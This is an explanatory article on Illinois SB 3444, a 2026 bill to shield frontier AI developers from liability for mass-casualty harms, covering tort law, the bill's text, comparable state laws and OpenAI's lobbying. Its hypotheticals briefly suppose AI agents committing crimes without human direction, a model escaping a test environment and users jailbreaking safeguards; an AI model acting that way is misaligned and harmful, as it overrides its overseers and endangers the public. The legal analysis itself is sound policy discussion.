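# The Illinois bill to shield AI developers from liability for catastrophes (SB 3444), and the dispute over it between OpenAI and Anthropic

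## The law on AI disasters before the Illinois bills

Illinois Senate Bill 3444 was a 2026 proposal to limit the liability of companies that develop frontier models, the most advanced AI models, which statutes usually identify by the computing power or money used to train them. A developer that had published certain safety documents would not have had to pay for a mass-casualty or billion-dollar disaster involving its model, unless it caused the disaster intentionally or recklessly. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, testified for the bill. Anthropic, a rival that makes the Claude models, opposed it and backed a different one. OpenAI later disowned the liability shield, and in July 2026 Illinois enacted another law, SB 315, which requires yearly outside audits of the largest developers.

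How much the shield would have changed depends on what injured people could already sue for. Most of that law is older than computers.

### Fault, defects and other people's crimes

If a warehouse full of fertilizer explodes and kills people in nearby houses, their families can sue the manufacturer, the dealer and the owner of the warehouse. An employer is generally liable for what its employees do on the job, so the families will sue the companies, regardless of who stacked the bags. These rules come from tort law, the law of compensation for injuries, which in the United States is mainly state law and largely made by judges.

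The usual ground for such a suit is negligence, a failure to take reasonable care. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), a legal paper on AI agents and crime, gives a formula that some scholars use and others dispute, under which conduct is negligent if P × L > B. P is commonly read as the probability of the accident, L as the loss if it happens, and B as the burden of preventing it. If the warehouse has a 1 in 10,000 chance of exploding each year and the explosion would cost $500 million, the expected loss is $50,000 a year. A company would be negligent if it declined to spend $20,000 a year on a stabilizer that would have prevented the explosion. It would be negligent even if nobody there had thought about the danger, as long as a reasonable manufacturer would have.

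Recklessness requires more than negligence. The managers must have known of a serious risk and disregarded it, for example by shipping a batch after the company's chemist warned them it was unstable. To prove this, the families need evidence of what the managers knew, such as a memo from the chemist, and a company that never investigated may have no such memo. Intent is narrower still, and requires that the managers wanted the explosion or knew it was practically certain. SB 3444 would have left developers open to liability for recklessness and intent, so it would mainly have protected companies that should have known of a risk but did not.

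Under strict liability, a company may have to pay for harm even if it took every reasonable precaution. The most relevant form here is product liability, which covers harm from defective products. The fertilizer might have a manufacturing defect (one contaminated batch), a design defect (a formula without the stabilizer) or a defect in its warnings (no label about keeping it away from fuel). The manufacturer can be liable for the contaminated batch however careful it was. For designs and warnings, many courts ask whether a safer alternative was reasonably available, which makes the test much like the one for negligence.

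Suppose instead that a customer buys the fertilizer, builds a truck bomb and kills a hundred people. The bomber is liable, but he is probably dead or in prison and has no money, so the families turn to the manufacturer. They have to show that the company's conduct was both a cause in fact and a proximate cause of the harm. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (Ayanian, 2026) explains that California's test for cause in fact is whether the conduct was a "substantial factor" in the harm. Proximate cause roughly means that harm of this kind was a foreseeable result of the conduct.

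A manufacturer sued over a bombing will reply that the bombing was a superseding cause, an act by someone else that breaks the chain between its conduct and the deaths. This defense sometimes succeeds. In 1998 a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of a suit by victims of the Oklahoma City bombing against a maker of ammonium nitrate, holding that the bombers' crime was the supervening cause. But an intervening act is not superseding when it falls within the risk that the defendant's conduct created. *Operational Agency* (2026), a paper on tracing fault through AI systems, cites this rule from the *Restatement of Torts*, an influential summary of American law. If a dealer sold ten tons of ammonium nitrate to a stranger who asked about detonators, the sale was careless because of the risk of a bombing, so a bombing would not break the chain.

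### When the product is an AI model

Suppose next that the bomber bought his fertilizer from a dealer who did nothing wrong and learned how to build the bomb from a chatbot. Nobody can sue the chatbot. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) says that American law treats an AI system like a dog, as an object that can injure people but cannot bear responsibility for it. The defendants would be the company that developed the model and perhaps a business that built it into a service. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that negligence and product liability already supply the basic tools for handling harms from AI-driven products. That seems right for a self-driving car with a faulty brake controller, but it is less obvious for a model whose dangerous output is text.

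It is unclear whether the model is a product. Courts have typically viewed software as a service, Ayanian notes, and if that view holds, the families cannot rely on strict product liability and must prove negligence. The best-known ruling the other way came from a federal trial court in Florida in May 2025. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued the company behind Character.AI, an app for talking with invented characters, after her 14-year-old son killed himself. The company argued that strict product liability did not apply because software is not a tangible good. The judge rejected that defense, according to Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*. *Is an AI Chatbot a “Product”?* (Edwards, Saxon and Harmon, 2025) explains that the ruling treated the app as a product only so far as the claims concerned defects in its design, not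 the ideas it expressed.

McWaters and Stubblefield (2026) read *Garcia* as part of a shift in the courts from "service" to "product". They may be right, but the evidence is thin. The ruling let a claim go forward without finding the company liable, and a trial court's decision binds no other court. The parties then settled before anyone decided the merits, which left the product question open, as Arnold & Porter's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* (2026) pointed out. Defendants are still contesting it. In May 2026 Google asked a judge to dismiss a suit over the suicide of a man who had used its Gemini chatbot. According to MLex's *Google moves to dismiss US case over Florida man's suicide* (2026), the company argued that the complaint was framed around design but was really about the chatbot's output, and that product liability claims over output have consistently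 failed.

The bomb case would fall on that line, because the same conversation could be described either way. The developer would say that the harm came from information, which product liability law does not cover and the First Amendment may protect. The families would say that it came from a design without adequate safeguards.

The other difficulty is causation, and scholars disagree about how much AI changes it. *Acting with AI* (2026) argues that language models strain the idea of foreseeability, because a developer cannot predict which error a model will make, and a user cannot predict what steps an AI agent will take to carry out a vague instruction. One answer is that the law seldom demands such precision; a fertilizer company, for example, need not foresee which warehouse will burn. *Acting with AI* accepts that general foreseeability helps to establish a duty of care, but finds that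 it does not settle how a court should divide fault among the developer, the user and anyone else involved.

The developer has a stronger defense if the bomber had to trick the model. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* expects developers to argue that a user who "jailbreaks" a model, or gets around its safeguards, breaks the chain of causation. *Operational Agency* accepts that a malicious prompt can be a superseding cause, but holds that the developer may still bear some liability for negligently making a tool so easy to exploit. The *Restatement* rule supports the same conclusion. If developers build safeguards because they expect people to seek help with weapons, it is hard to call such a person unforeseeable. Whether the safeguards were reasonable is a separate question, and a jury might well find that they were.

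Courts had begun to face these arguments in 2026, mostly in cases about suicide and violence by single users. In San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), a judge took up a petition to coordinate suits against OpenAI, and by October the coordinated proceeding included many of the private suits filed in California. According to the National Law Review, the plaintiffs' claims include strict product liability, negligence and failure to warn. In a separate federal case, the family of a man who killed his mother and then himself says that ChatGPT fed his delusions. OpenAI failed to have that suit dismissed or paused, as The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reported, but the company's motion concerned an overlapping state case, not causation.

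The closest case to the bomb example concerns the mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. A widow says that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack that killed her husband. OpenAI answered that it had no way of knowing his plans and no duty to give a warning that might have stopped him, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The widow replied in October 2026 that the First Amendment does not protect the company from her suit, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

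States have also sued OpenAI. Eight attorneys general filed separate but coordinated suits on October 14, 2026, and Florida had sued in June. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that the states' main charge is that OpenAI made unfounded claims of safety. A state could therefore win without the court deciding when a developer must compensate the victims of a user's crime. The complaints also address AI agents that commit computer crimes their users did not intend, and Iowa has a separate count about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. None of the fatal incidents behind these suits came close to the scale of 100 deaths or serious injuries that SB 3444 addressed.

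### What California and New York require

While the courts dealt with compensation, California and New York passed laws aimed at prevention. California enacted the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) in September 2025. New York enacted the RAISE Act that December and overhauled it in the spring of 2026 to bring it close to California's law. According to *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, the laws share a template, covering models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and putting the heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

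Those large developers must publish a safety framework describing how they test for and limit catastrophic risks, and a report when they release a new frontier model. California counts a risk as catastrophic if a model could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must come from the model helping someone make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without human supervision, or escaping its developer's or user's control. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine calls New York's definition virtually identical. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), a summary from another law firm, gives New York a threshold of 100 people, which matches the RAISE Act before its overhaul.

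Developers must also report serious safety incidents to the state, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. Neither state requires an independent audit. New York's penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

Such penalties go to the state. A comparable law for the fertilizer company would require it to publish a safe storage plan and report any explosion, and would fine it for failing to do so. The families across the road would still have to bring their own suit under the same uncertain rules. The published plan might help them show what the company knew, or help the company show that it took care.

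### The federal gap and the push for preemption

As of April 2026, no federal law settled who is responsible if an AI system sets off a large-scale disaster, according to *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits* (Tolomia, 2026). The debate in Washington was mostly about whether states should be allowed to regulate AI. Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law can override state law, which lawyers call preemption. Depending on its wording, the federal law can block tort suits as well as override state statutes.

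In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. *A deal not worth making*, an October 2025 issue of the AI policy newsletter Transformer, reported that Senator Ted Cruz and the AI industry were still pressing for federal preemption of state AI laws. Two policy writers, Dean Ball and Anton Leicht, were urging AI safety advocates to accept broad preemption in exchange for federal rules on frontier models. Transformer's editor, Shakeel Hashim, thought this was a bad deal and unlikely to happen, since a future attempt would probably need 60 Senate votes. He preferred a federal law on frontier safety that would override state rules only on that subject.

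Senator Cynthia Lummis sponsored a bill that would give AI companies immunity from civil suits in certain cases, and she said OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was "in agreement" with her on it. Then in December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so states could still pass their own AI laws when the Illinois bills appeared in February 2026. The White House was hostile to such laws, but there was no federal standard to replace them.

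### How a bill moves in Illinois

The Illinois Senate's *Senate Journal* (2025) sets out the chamber's rules, which give its leaders a great deal of control. After a senator files a bill, the clerk reads its title and the bill goes automatically to the Committee on Assignments. The Senate President appoints four of that committee's six members. The committee decides whether another committee considers the bill, and in even-numbered years the rules limit it to sending on budget bills and those it deems urgent or of substantial importance to the operation of government. If a committee approves the bill, it goes to the full Senate for a second reading, when senators can amend it, and a third, when they vote. Passage requires the votes of 30 of the 59 senators. The House then repeats the process.

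The President also sets deadlines. A bill that misses the deadline for leaving committee returns to Assignments, a step called re-referral. Many Illinois bills end this way, without a recorded vote against them. The Illinois General Assembly's *HB3506* (2025) shows that a House bill to require yearly outside audits of AI developers went back to the House's equivalent committee in April 2025. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) shows that Senator Bill Cunningham filed SB 3444 on February 4 and that it reached the Executive Committee on February 17 and a panel on AI and social media the next day. The Senate set four successive deadlines for it, and on May 22 it also went back to Assignments. Re-referral does not formally kill a bill, because Assignments can release it again at any time before the two-year legislature ends, which for SB 3444 is in January 2027.

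Lawmakers can also move a proposal into a different bill. The Illinois constitution requires each house to read a bill by title on three different days (Miller, 2023, *Question of the day*), which is inconvenient when lawmakers reach a deal late in the session. So legislators file "shell bills" in advance, which make a trivial change to an existing law and carry the word "TECH" in their description. They filed more than 1,300 in 2025, according to The Caucus Blog's *Pulling Back the Curtain* (2025). Once a shell bill has passed its early stages, lawmakers can adopt an amendment that replaces its whole text, and the bill can move straight to a final vote. Courts rarely examine this practice, because judges presume that a bill passed properly once the leaders of both houses certify that it did.

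SB 315 began as a technical change to the section that names the Predatory Loan Prevention Act, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315* (2025). *IL SB0315* (2026), from the bill-tracking service LegiScan, shows that the bill missed a deadline in April 2025 and sat in the Senate's Assignments Committee for more than a year, with two of its three Senate readings already done. In May 2026 senators took it out of the committee and replaced everything after the enacting clause with an AI safety act. LegiScan still lists its title as "BUSINESS-TECH".

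## What SB 3444 said

SB 3444, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), is a six-page bill that Senator Bill Cunningham, a Democrat, filed in full on February 4. The legislature's record lists no amendments, so the filed text is the only official version.

The core of the bill is one sentence in Section 10. It says a developer "shall not be held liable for critical harms" if it did not cause them intentionally or recklessly and if it published a safety framework (which the bill calls a safety and security protocol) and a transparency report about the model. The remaining sections define the terms, list what the documents must contain and give developers several other ways to qualify for the protection.

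That sentence doesn't distinguish between kinds of claim, so it would have blocked strict product liability claims as well as negligence claims. It also has no exception for suits by the state. But it would have protected only developers, meaning people or organizations that have trained or started to train a frontier model, and not businesses that only built a service on someone else's model.

### Which models

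A model is a frontier model under the bill if its training used more than 10²⁶ computing operations or if its "compute cost" exceeds $100 million. Much of the bill's wording resembles the RAISE Act as New York's legislature passed it in 2025, before its later overhaul. That version, reproduced in AGORA's online archive of AI laws as *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025), generally required a model to exceed both thresholds.

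New York also specified how to calculate the cost. A developer was to count only the computing for the final training run, at average published prices for cloud computing in the United States. SB 3444 has no such rule. If a developer spends $50 million on experiments and failed runs and then $60 million on the final run, the model cost $60 million by New York's method, but in Illinois the developer could argue that it cost $110 million. A company near the threshold had a reason to count low in New York, where passing it brought duties, but would have had a reason to count high in Illinois, where passing it would have brought protection from lawsuits.

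The bill set no minimum revenue, so a start-up with one expensive model would have qualified on the same terms as Google. A developer of cheaper models would not have qualified. If its model helped someone kill 100 people, it would have faced ordinary negligence law, from which the bill would have exempted qualifying developers. PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability* (2026) pointed out that the EU's threshold for the riskiest general-purpose models is 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the Illinois figure. The developers of some models that the EU regulates most heavily would therefore have had no shield in Illinois.

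The bill's definition describes an AI model as a "component of a system". Elena Gurevich, an attorney who works on AI, argued that this departs from the California and New York laws and could cover components that are not AI, according to PPC Land, a digital marketing trade publication. She is right about California, whose definition refers to a system, but New York's 2025 text did include components. The objection probably makes little practical difference, because a component that is not AI is very unlikely to have gone through 10²⁶ operations of training.

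### Which disasters

A critical harm has to be large, and it has to come about in one of two ways. It is large enough if at least 100 people die or suffer serious injury, or if there is at least $1 billion in damage to "rights in property". A frontier model must also have caused or "materially enabled" the harm through one of these routes:

- the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
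- conduct with no meaningful human intervention that would be a crime if a human did it, where the crime is one that requires intent, recklessness or negligence (soliciting or abetting such a crime also counts)

Tolomia's summary in Quartz and Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026) wrongly listed the development of such a weapon as a third kind of critical harm, alongside the casualties and the property damage. These summaries make the shield look wider than it was. If a model helped someone make a nerve agent that killed five people, the developer would have been immune under their version, but the victims' families could still have sued under the actual text.

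Many large disasters would fall outside both routes. If doctors relied on a model that recommended wrong doses and 150 patients died, the shield would not apply, because no weapon was involved and the doctors made the final decisions. California's law, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, has a category for escaped models. SB 3444 has no such category, so it would cover a disaster involving an escaped model only if the model had also helped with a weapon or done something criminal on its own.

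The bill's definition of critical harm is nearly word for word the same as the one in New York's 2025 text. New York used it to define the disasters that large developers had to guard against, while SB 3444 used it to define those for which developers would not have to pay. Under the New York text, large developers could not release a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and the attorney general could seek up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The text also preserved people's existing rights to sue, as AGORA's copy shows. By the time SB 3444 used the definition, New York's governor had already proposed replacing its wording, as Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025) reported.

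New York's second route to a critical harm covered crimes that require intent, recklessness or gross negligence. SB 3444 lowered gross negligence to negligence, so more of what an AI agent might do would count as a critical harm. In a law that imposes duties, this change would have been stricter for developers, but in SB 3444 it widened their immunity.

SB 3444 also dropped New York's test for harm that a person inflicts with a model's help. New York attributed such harm to the developer only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor, the person's conduct was foreseeable, and better design or security could reasonably have prevented the harm. Under SB 3444, harms that fail this test could still count as critical. The practical effect may be small, because a developer whose conduct was not a substantial factor would usually win a lawsuit without the shield.

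At least one change narrowed the shield. New York counted damage to rights in "money or property", while SB 3444 counted only property. If an AI agent took $1.5 billion from bank accounts, the victims could argue that they had lost money, not property, and that the developer was still liable. They might well lose, since the law often treats money as property.

The bill also leaves "serious injury" undefined. Suppose a pathogen kills 60 people and puts 80 more in the hospital for a week. This is a critical harm only if a week in the hospital counts as a serious injury. Because the bill could protect the developer only if the harm is critical, the developer's lawyers would argue that the survivors were seriously injured, and the survivors' lawyers would dispute it.

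It is also unclear which harms a court should add together. California's definition of catastrophic risk refers to a single incident, but SB 3444's definition of critical harm does not. If an AI agent cheated 10,000 people out of property worth $100,000 each over three years, the total would be $1 billion. The developer might then claim immunity against all 10,000, although no single theft was a catastrophe. The bill also has no rule for which death toll to use if an outbreak has killed 40 people when the first family sues and 100 by the time of the trial.

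### Four cases

The table applies the definition to four disasters. In each case, the developer is careless but not reckless, has published both documents and followed its protocol until the release. Without the shield, the victims could win a negligence suit. In the cases with deaths, nobody else is seriously injured and property damage is below $1 billion.

| Disaster | Large enough? | By one of the two routes? | Is the developer shielded? |
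|---|---|---|---|
| A terrorist makes a pathogen with the model's help, and it kills 300 people | Yes | Yes, a biological weapon | Yes |
| The same pathogen kills 40 people | No, fewer than 100 casualties | Yes, a biological weapon | No |
| An AI agent acting on its own commits a crime that does $2 billion in property damage | Yes | Yes, autonomous conduct that would be a crime | Yes |
| Hackers use the model in a cyberattack that they direct, and it kills 200 people | Yes | No, humans directed it and there was no listed weapon | No |

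The first two cases differ only in the number of deaths, and the developer is protected in the worse one. If a court awarded $5 million for each death, the developer would owe $200 million for 40 deaths and $495 million for 99. It would owe nothing for 100 deaths, or for the 300 in the first case, for which ordinary negligence law would have required $1.5 billion. The families could still sue the terrorist, or another company that had been careless, such as a laboratory supplier that sold him equipment without the usual checks.

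The outcome of the fourth case depends on how much the hackers did themselves. If they chose every target and approved every step, there was clearly meaningful human intervention. But if one of them told an AI agent to shut down a region's hospitals and the agent did the rest over two days, the developer could argue that there was no meaningful intervention after the first instruction. If a court agreed, the liability shield would cover the 200 deaths. The bill does not define "meaningful", and the developer's argument would get stronger as agents needed less supervision.

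The third case is difficult to apply because whether something is a crime often depends on what the person intended or knew. If an agent deletes a bank's records by mistake, a human who did the same thing deliberately would have committed a crime, but one who pressed the wrong key probably would not have. To apply the second route, a court would have to imagine a human in the agent's place and decide what that human was thinking. The bill contains no guidance on how to do this.

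The bill's reach is also limited because Illinois can change its own tort law but not Indiana's. If the pathogen spread to Indiana, families there could try to sue under Indiana law, and a court would have to decide which state's law applied.

### What the developer had to do

The developer must not have "intentionally or recklessly" caused the critical harms. The bill does not define either word, and it applies them to the harm rather than to the developer's conduct. Suppose an employee warns managers that their model gives useful advice on poisoning one person's food, and they release it anyway. A terrorist then gets similar advice, makes a chemical weapon and kills 300 people. The managers were reckless about a single poisoning, but the wording leaves room to argue over whether the developer recklessly caused the critical harm. The developer would argue that it did not, because it never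 knowingly disregarded a risk of mass killing. The families would answer that anyone who knew of the smaller risk must have seen the larger one.

The second condition is the protocol, which describes how the developer manages, assesses and reduces the risk of critical harm. Section 15 requires a "high-level summary" of:

- how the developer tests for reasonably foreseeable critical harms
- the thresholds it uses to decide whether a model poses a critical risk, how it judges whether a model has reached one, and examples of what it may do in that case
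- its safeguards, and how it assesses whether they work
- whether and how it will use third parties to assess the risks, the model's capabilities or the safeguards
- its cybersecurity, including how it protects the weights of unreleased models (the learned numbers that make up a model) from theft or tampering
- how it will monitor for critical harm and respond, if it deploys the model itself
- how it decides that a model presents new risks and needs further assessment

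California requires much of the same content from large developers, along with some items that SB 3444 omits, such as the risks of a company using its own models internally. Section 15 of SB 3444 sets no minimum standard for the tests or the safeguards. A developer could satisfy the item on third parties by writing that it will not use any. It has to illustrate what it might do when a model crosses a threshold, but it could release the model anyway.

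The transparency report, which is shorter, names the model and summarizes the results of the tests done under the protocol and what the developer did about any risks it found. The developer must publish the report on its website when it releases the model.

The developer may redact both documents as needed to protect the model's security, trade secrets and "proprietary information". Some secrecy is reasonable, since a detailed account of a model's weaknesses could help an attacker. Other states have also allowed redactions, but with more control over them. California requires the developer to describe and justify its redactions, as far as it safely can, and to keep the redacted information for five years. New York's 2025 text gave the attorney general access to the protocol on request, with only the redactions that federal law required. SB 3444 has neither rule, so an outsider could not tell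 whether a redaction hid a trade secret or an embarrassing test result.

The developer must also have "adhered" to its protocol, but only before the model's release. For example, a developer could promise in its protocol to watch for people seeking help with weapons and close their accounts within a day, follow the protocol until release, and then cut the monitoring team. If a user whom the team would have caught later made a pathogen, the developer would still have met the condition. Section 15 requires the developer to describe its post-release monitoring, but the shield does not depend on whether it carries out the plan. In California, a large developer can face a penalty whenever it fails to follow its own framework, including after release.

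The developer could still lose the shield if abandoning the plan was reckless. The families could try to prove that it was if the managers knew that cutting the team created a serious risk. If nobody at the company thought about the risk, the developer was only careless and would keep the shield.

The condition also gives developers a reason to promise little. A company that commits to six months of outside testing but stops after five has not adhered to its protocol and loses the shield, while one that commits to "appropriate internal testing" can hardly fail to comply. The more careful company may therefore end up with less protection, even though its more detailed protocol would be more useful to the public.

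How the bill applies to harm that occurs before a model's release is less clear. If an agent running on an unreleased model breaks out of a test environment and commits a billion-dollar crime, the developer has had no occasion to publish a transparency report. On a plain reading, the developer could not meet the ordinary conditions and would need one of the alternatives described below.

### Exemptions and alternatives

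The conditions that a developer publish a protocol and a transparency report do not apply to a new model if the developer "does not reasonably foresee any material difference" in capabilities or risk of critical harm between that model and one it evaluated earlier. PPC Land described this as a waiver of the protocol alone, but the text covers the transparency report too.

There is a practical case for this, because companies update their models often and a full report on every small revision would tell readers little. The danger is that many small changes add up. The text partly guards against that by requiring the comparison to be with a model the developer actually evaluated, so a developer cannot justify a third version by pointing to an unevaluated second one. But the developer makes the judgment itself, and nobody would review it unless a disaster led to a lawsuit. In that case, the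 word "reasonably" would let a court reject an implausible claim.

Section 10(b) offers another way around the conditions on the shield in Section 10(a). A developer counts as having complied with Section 10(a) if it has produced a protocol "in a manner substantially similar to this Act" and also does one of two things.

A developer can agree to be bound by the safety and security requirements adopted under Article 56 of the EU's AI Act, which provides for codes of practice. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) describes the existing code as a voluntary tool prepared by independent experts. One of its three chapters covers the safety and security of the most advanced models. The signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon, but not Meta. xAI has signed only the safety chapter. Most of the leading American developers could therefore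 have used this route without signing anything new.

It is debatable whether signing a voluntary code means agreeing to be bound. A signatory can use the code to show that it complies with the AI Act, but it can also do so in other ways. Article 56, according to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, also lets the Commission approve a code and give it "general validity" in the EU, and "bound" would fit a code with that status better. In either case, SB 3444 requires only that the developer agree, so a developer that signed the code and then ignored it would still have agreed.

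The alternative is an agreement with a federal agency. The agreement must give the agency access to the developer's frontier models for research and evaluation, and must facilitate evaluations of risks such as cyber and biological ones. It must also allow the government to release information about its evaluations of models that are already public.

Several developers had agreements of roughly this kind. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, announced the first two, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, they were to give its AI Safety Institute access to each company's major new models before and after release. The institute later became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding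 Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and reported that the center had completed more than 40 evaluations. These agreements appear to meet the requirements on access and evaluation, but neither announcement mentions a right for the government to publish its findings, so a developer might have had to renegotiate.

A developer would still have a qualifying agreement if its model failed every test in the evaluation. But if the agency told the developer that the model could help with a biological weapon, the developer would then know of the risk, which the families would need to show to prove recklessness.

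This assumes that recklessness would still matter, but the bill's drafting is weakest on this point. Section 10(b) treats the developer as having complied with "subsection (a)", which includes both the publication conditions and the condition that the developer did not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly. On a literal reading, a developer that wrote a protocol and signed the EU code would be treated as meeting all of these conditions, and would be immune even if it had knowingly disregarded the danger.

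This reading has some support in the bill's text. The exemption for similar models refers to "the requirements of paragraphs (1) and (2)", which are the two publication conditions. The drafters therefore had a phrase for those conditions alone, but they did not use it in Section 10(b). However, "complied with" is an odd way to describe not having been reckless, since people comply with requirements such as publishing a report. Courts also try to avoid absurd results, such as immunity for a company that deliberately caused a massacre. A court would probably have kept the condition on intent and recklessness, but the developer's lawyers would have had a serious argument against it. The sponsor could have removed that argument by repeating the exemption's phrase in Section 10(b).

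Under Section 25, a developer also counts as complying with the whole Act if it complies with another state's "substantially similar" safety framework for frontier models. California's SB 53 was the obvious candidate. If a court found it similar enough, a company that obeyed SB 53 would have received immunity in Illinois, although SB 53 gives it none in California. AGORA's copy of the law shows that it does not limit any existing rights or remedies.

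This route would have been stricter than the EU one in an important respect, because the developer would have had to comply with the other state's law, not just agree to it. For a large developer in California, that includes following its own framework after release. But a company that found this too demanding could have used the EU code instead.

### Enforcement and expiry

SB 3444 made publishing a safety plan a condition of the liability shield. A developer that published nothing would have broken no rule, but it would have remained subject to the ordinary law of negligence and product liability. Munis (2026), in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground*, described the plan as a requirement that the bill had no measure for enforcing, though strictly speaking it was optional.

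A developer that relies on a federal agreement must certify to the Illinois attorney general that the agreement meets the requirements. The only violation the bill describes is making a materially false or misleading statement in that certification or leaving out a material fact, and it sets no penalty for doing so. The bill does not give the attorney general power to investigate or sue, and it does not require certification from a developer that relies on the EU code or another state's law. Unlike the laws in California and New York, it does not require developers to report serious incidents.

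The shield could still have been a strong incentive to publish. Suppose a developer faces a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of having to pay for a $2 billion disaster. Its expected cost is $2 million a year, twice California's maximum penalty for a single violation. If it could remove that cost by publishing two documents, it would almost certainly publish them. But the incentive would have applied only to what the bill required. Once the company had the shield, spending another $500,000 on better safeguards after release would not have reduced what it owed for such a disaster, unless leaving them out would have been reckless.

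The last provision would have ended the Act once a federal statute or regulation imposed "overlapping requirements" on developers of frontier models. This fits OpenAI's aim of having a federal framework in place of differing state rules. But the clause is very broad, because the bill does not specify how much overlap is enough or who decides. A modest federal regulation requiring developers to publish test results might have ended the whole Act.

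If an overlapping federal law made the Act stop applying, the liability shield would have ended too, even if the federal law gave developers no protection. The bill has no provision for disasters that had already happened. If a pathogen killed 300 people in March and Congress passed an overlapping law in June, the developer would claim the immunity that existed at the time of the deaths. The families would respond that the Act no longer applied, and a court would have to decide.

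## OpenAI's testimony for the bill

In August 2024, eighteen months before Senator Cunningham filed SB 3444, OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California bill by State Senator Scott Wiener that would have exposed frontier developers to more lawsuits. The bill would have required them to take "reasonable care" that their models did not cause a catastrophe, be able to shut the models down, and file a statement of compliance with the attorney general. A company that broke these rules would have risked a lawsuit and civil penalties, according to Digital Insurance's *OpenAI says California's controversial AI bill will hurt innovation*.

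Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, gave the company's reasons in a 2024 letter to Wiener, *Senate Bill 1047 (Wiener)*. He argued that the risk of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons was a national security matter that federal agencies had the expertise to manage, and that the country would be less well protected if states competed with those agencies for the few qualified people. He also warned that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation and that SB 1047 could drive companies out of California. He said states could still pass laws on subjects such as deepfakes and bias in hiring.

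Wiener replied that the letter did not criticize a single provision of the bill, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). He was nearly right. The letter mentions the bill's safety protocols and the state bodies that would have enforced them, but its objection is that a state would be in charge, which would apply to almost any state law on catastrophic risk. The letter never mentions liability, so it is poor evidence of what OpenAI thought about lawsuits. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 that September.

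OpenAI raised the issue of liability in March 2025, in a submission to the White House, which was collecting proposals for its AI Action Plan. Chris Lehane (2025), then the company's vice president of global affairs, proposed a voluntary partnership between AI companies and the federal government. Companies would share what they knew about their models' risks and abilities, and in return the government would give them "liability protections including preemption from state-based regulations that focus on frontier model security". Lehane cited SB 1047 as an example and complained about the uncertainty that "some state-based liability regimes" create. In an interview that Insurance Journal (2025) reported, he said that part of the incentive to join should be that companies "don't have to go through the state stuff".

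It is unclear how much protection OpenAI wanted. If the company wanted only exemption from laws like SB 1047, the family of someone killed in a disaster could still have sued for negligence. But the word "including" suggests that it wanted more than preemption, and "liability regime" could mean ordinary tort law. On either reading, the proposal resembled SB 3444 in offering companies legal protection in exchange for voluntary cooperation on safety. A footnote in the submission acknowledges that federal preemption would require an act of Congress. Illinois could limit its own tort law without one.

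### The letter to Governor Newsom

In August 2025, while California was considering SB 53, OpenAI made a narrower request. Lehane (2025), in *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, asked Newsom to treat a frontier developer as meeting the state's requirements if it either signed a parallel set of rules, such as the EU's code of practice, or made a safety agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI had just announced that it would sign the EU code and had committed to letting the federal testing center, CAISI, evaluate its models, so it would probably have qualified under both options.

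Lehane's main reason was that states could not do the most demanding safety tests, which require sensitive information and national security expertise. He said that if California wanted safer models, it should reward companies for working with the agencies that could test them. He also argued that Chinese companies were unlikely to obey state laws and would benefit if inconsistent rules slowed their American competitors. The next day, OpenAI (2025) warned in a summary of the letter that a patchwork of state rules could slow innovation without improving safety.

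Section 10(b) of SB 3444 contains close versions of both routes. The Illinois version is somewhat stricter, because the developer must also have written a safety protocol and the federal agreement must contain certain terms. The letter came six months before the bill.

Under Lehane's proposal, a developer that signed the EU code would not have had to meet California's separate safety requirements, but people injured by its model could still have sued it. Under SB 3444, signing the code would have helped the developer avoid liability for those injuries. The letter mentions liability only once, when it asks California not to impose on smaller developers and startups "a liability regime that pushes them out". SB 3444 would have protected developers of the most expensive models, but not startups with cheap ones.

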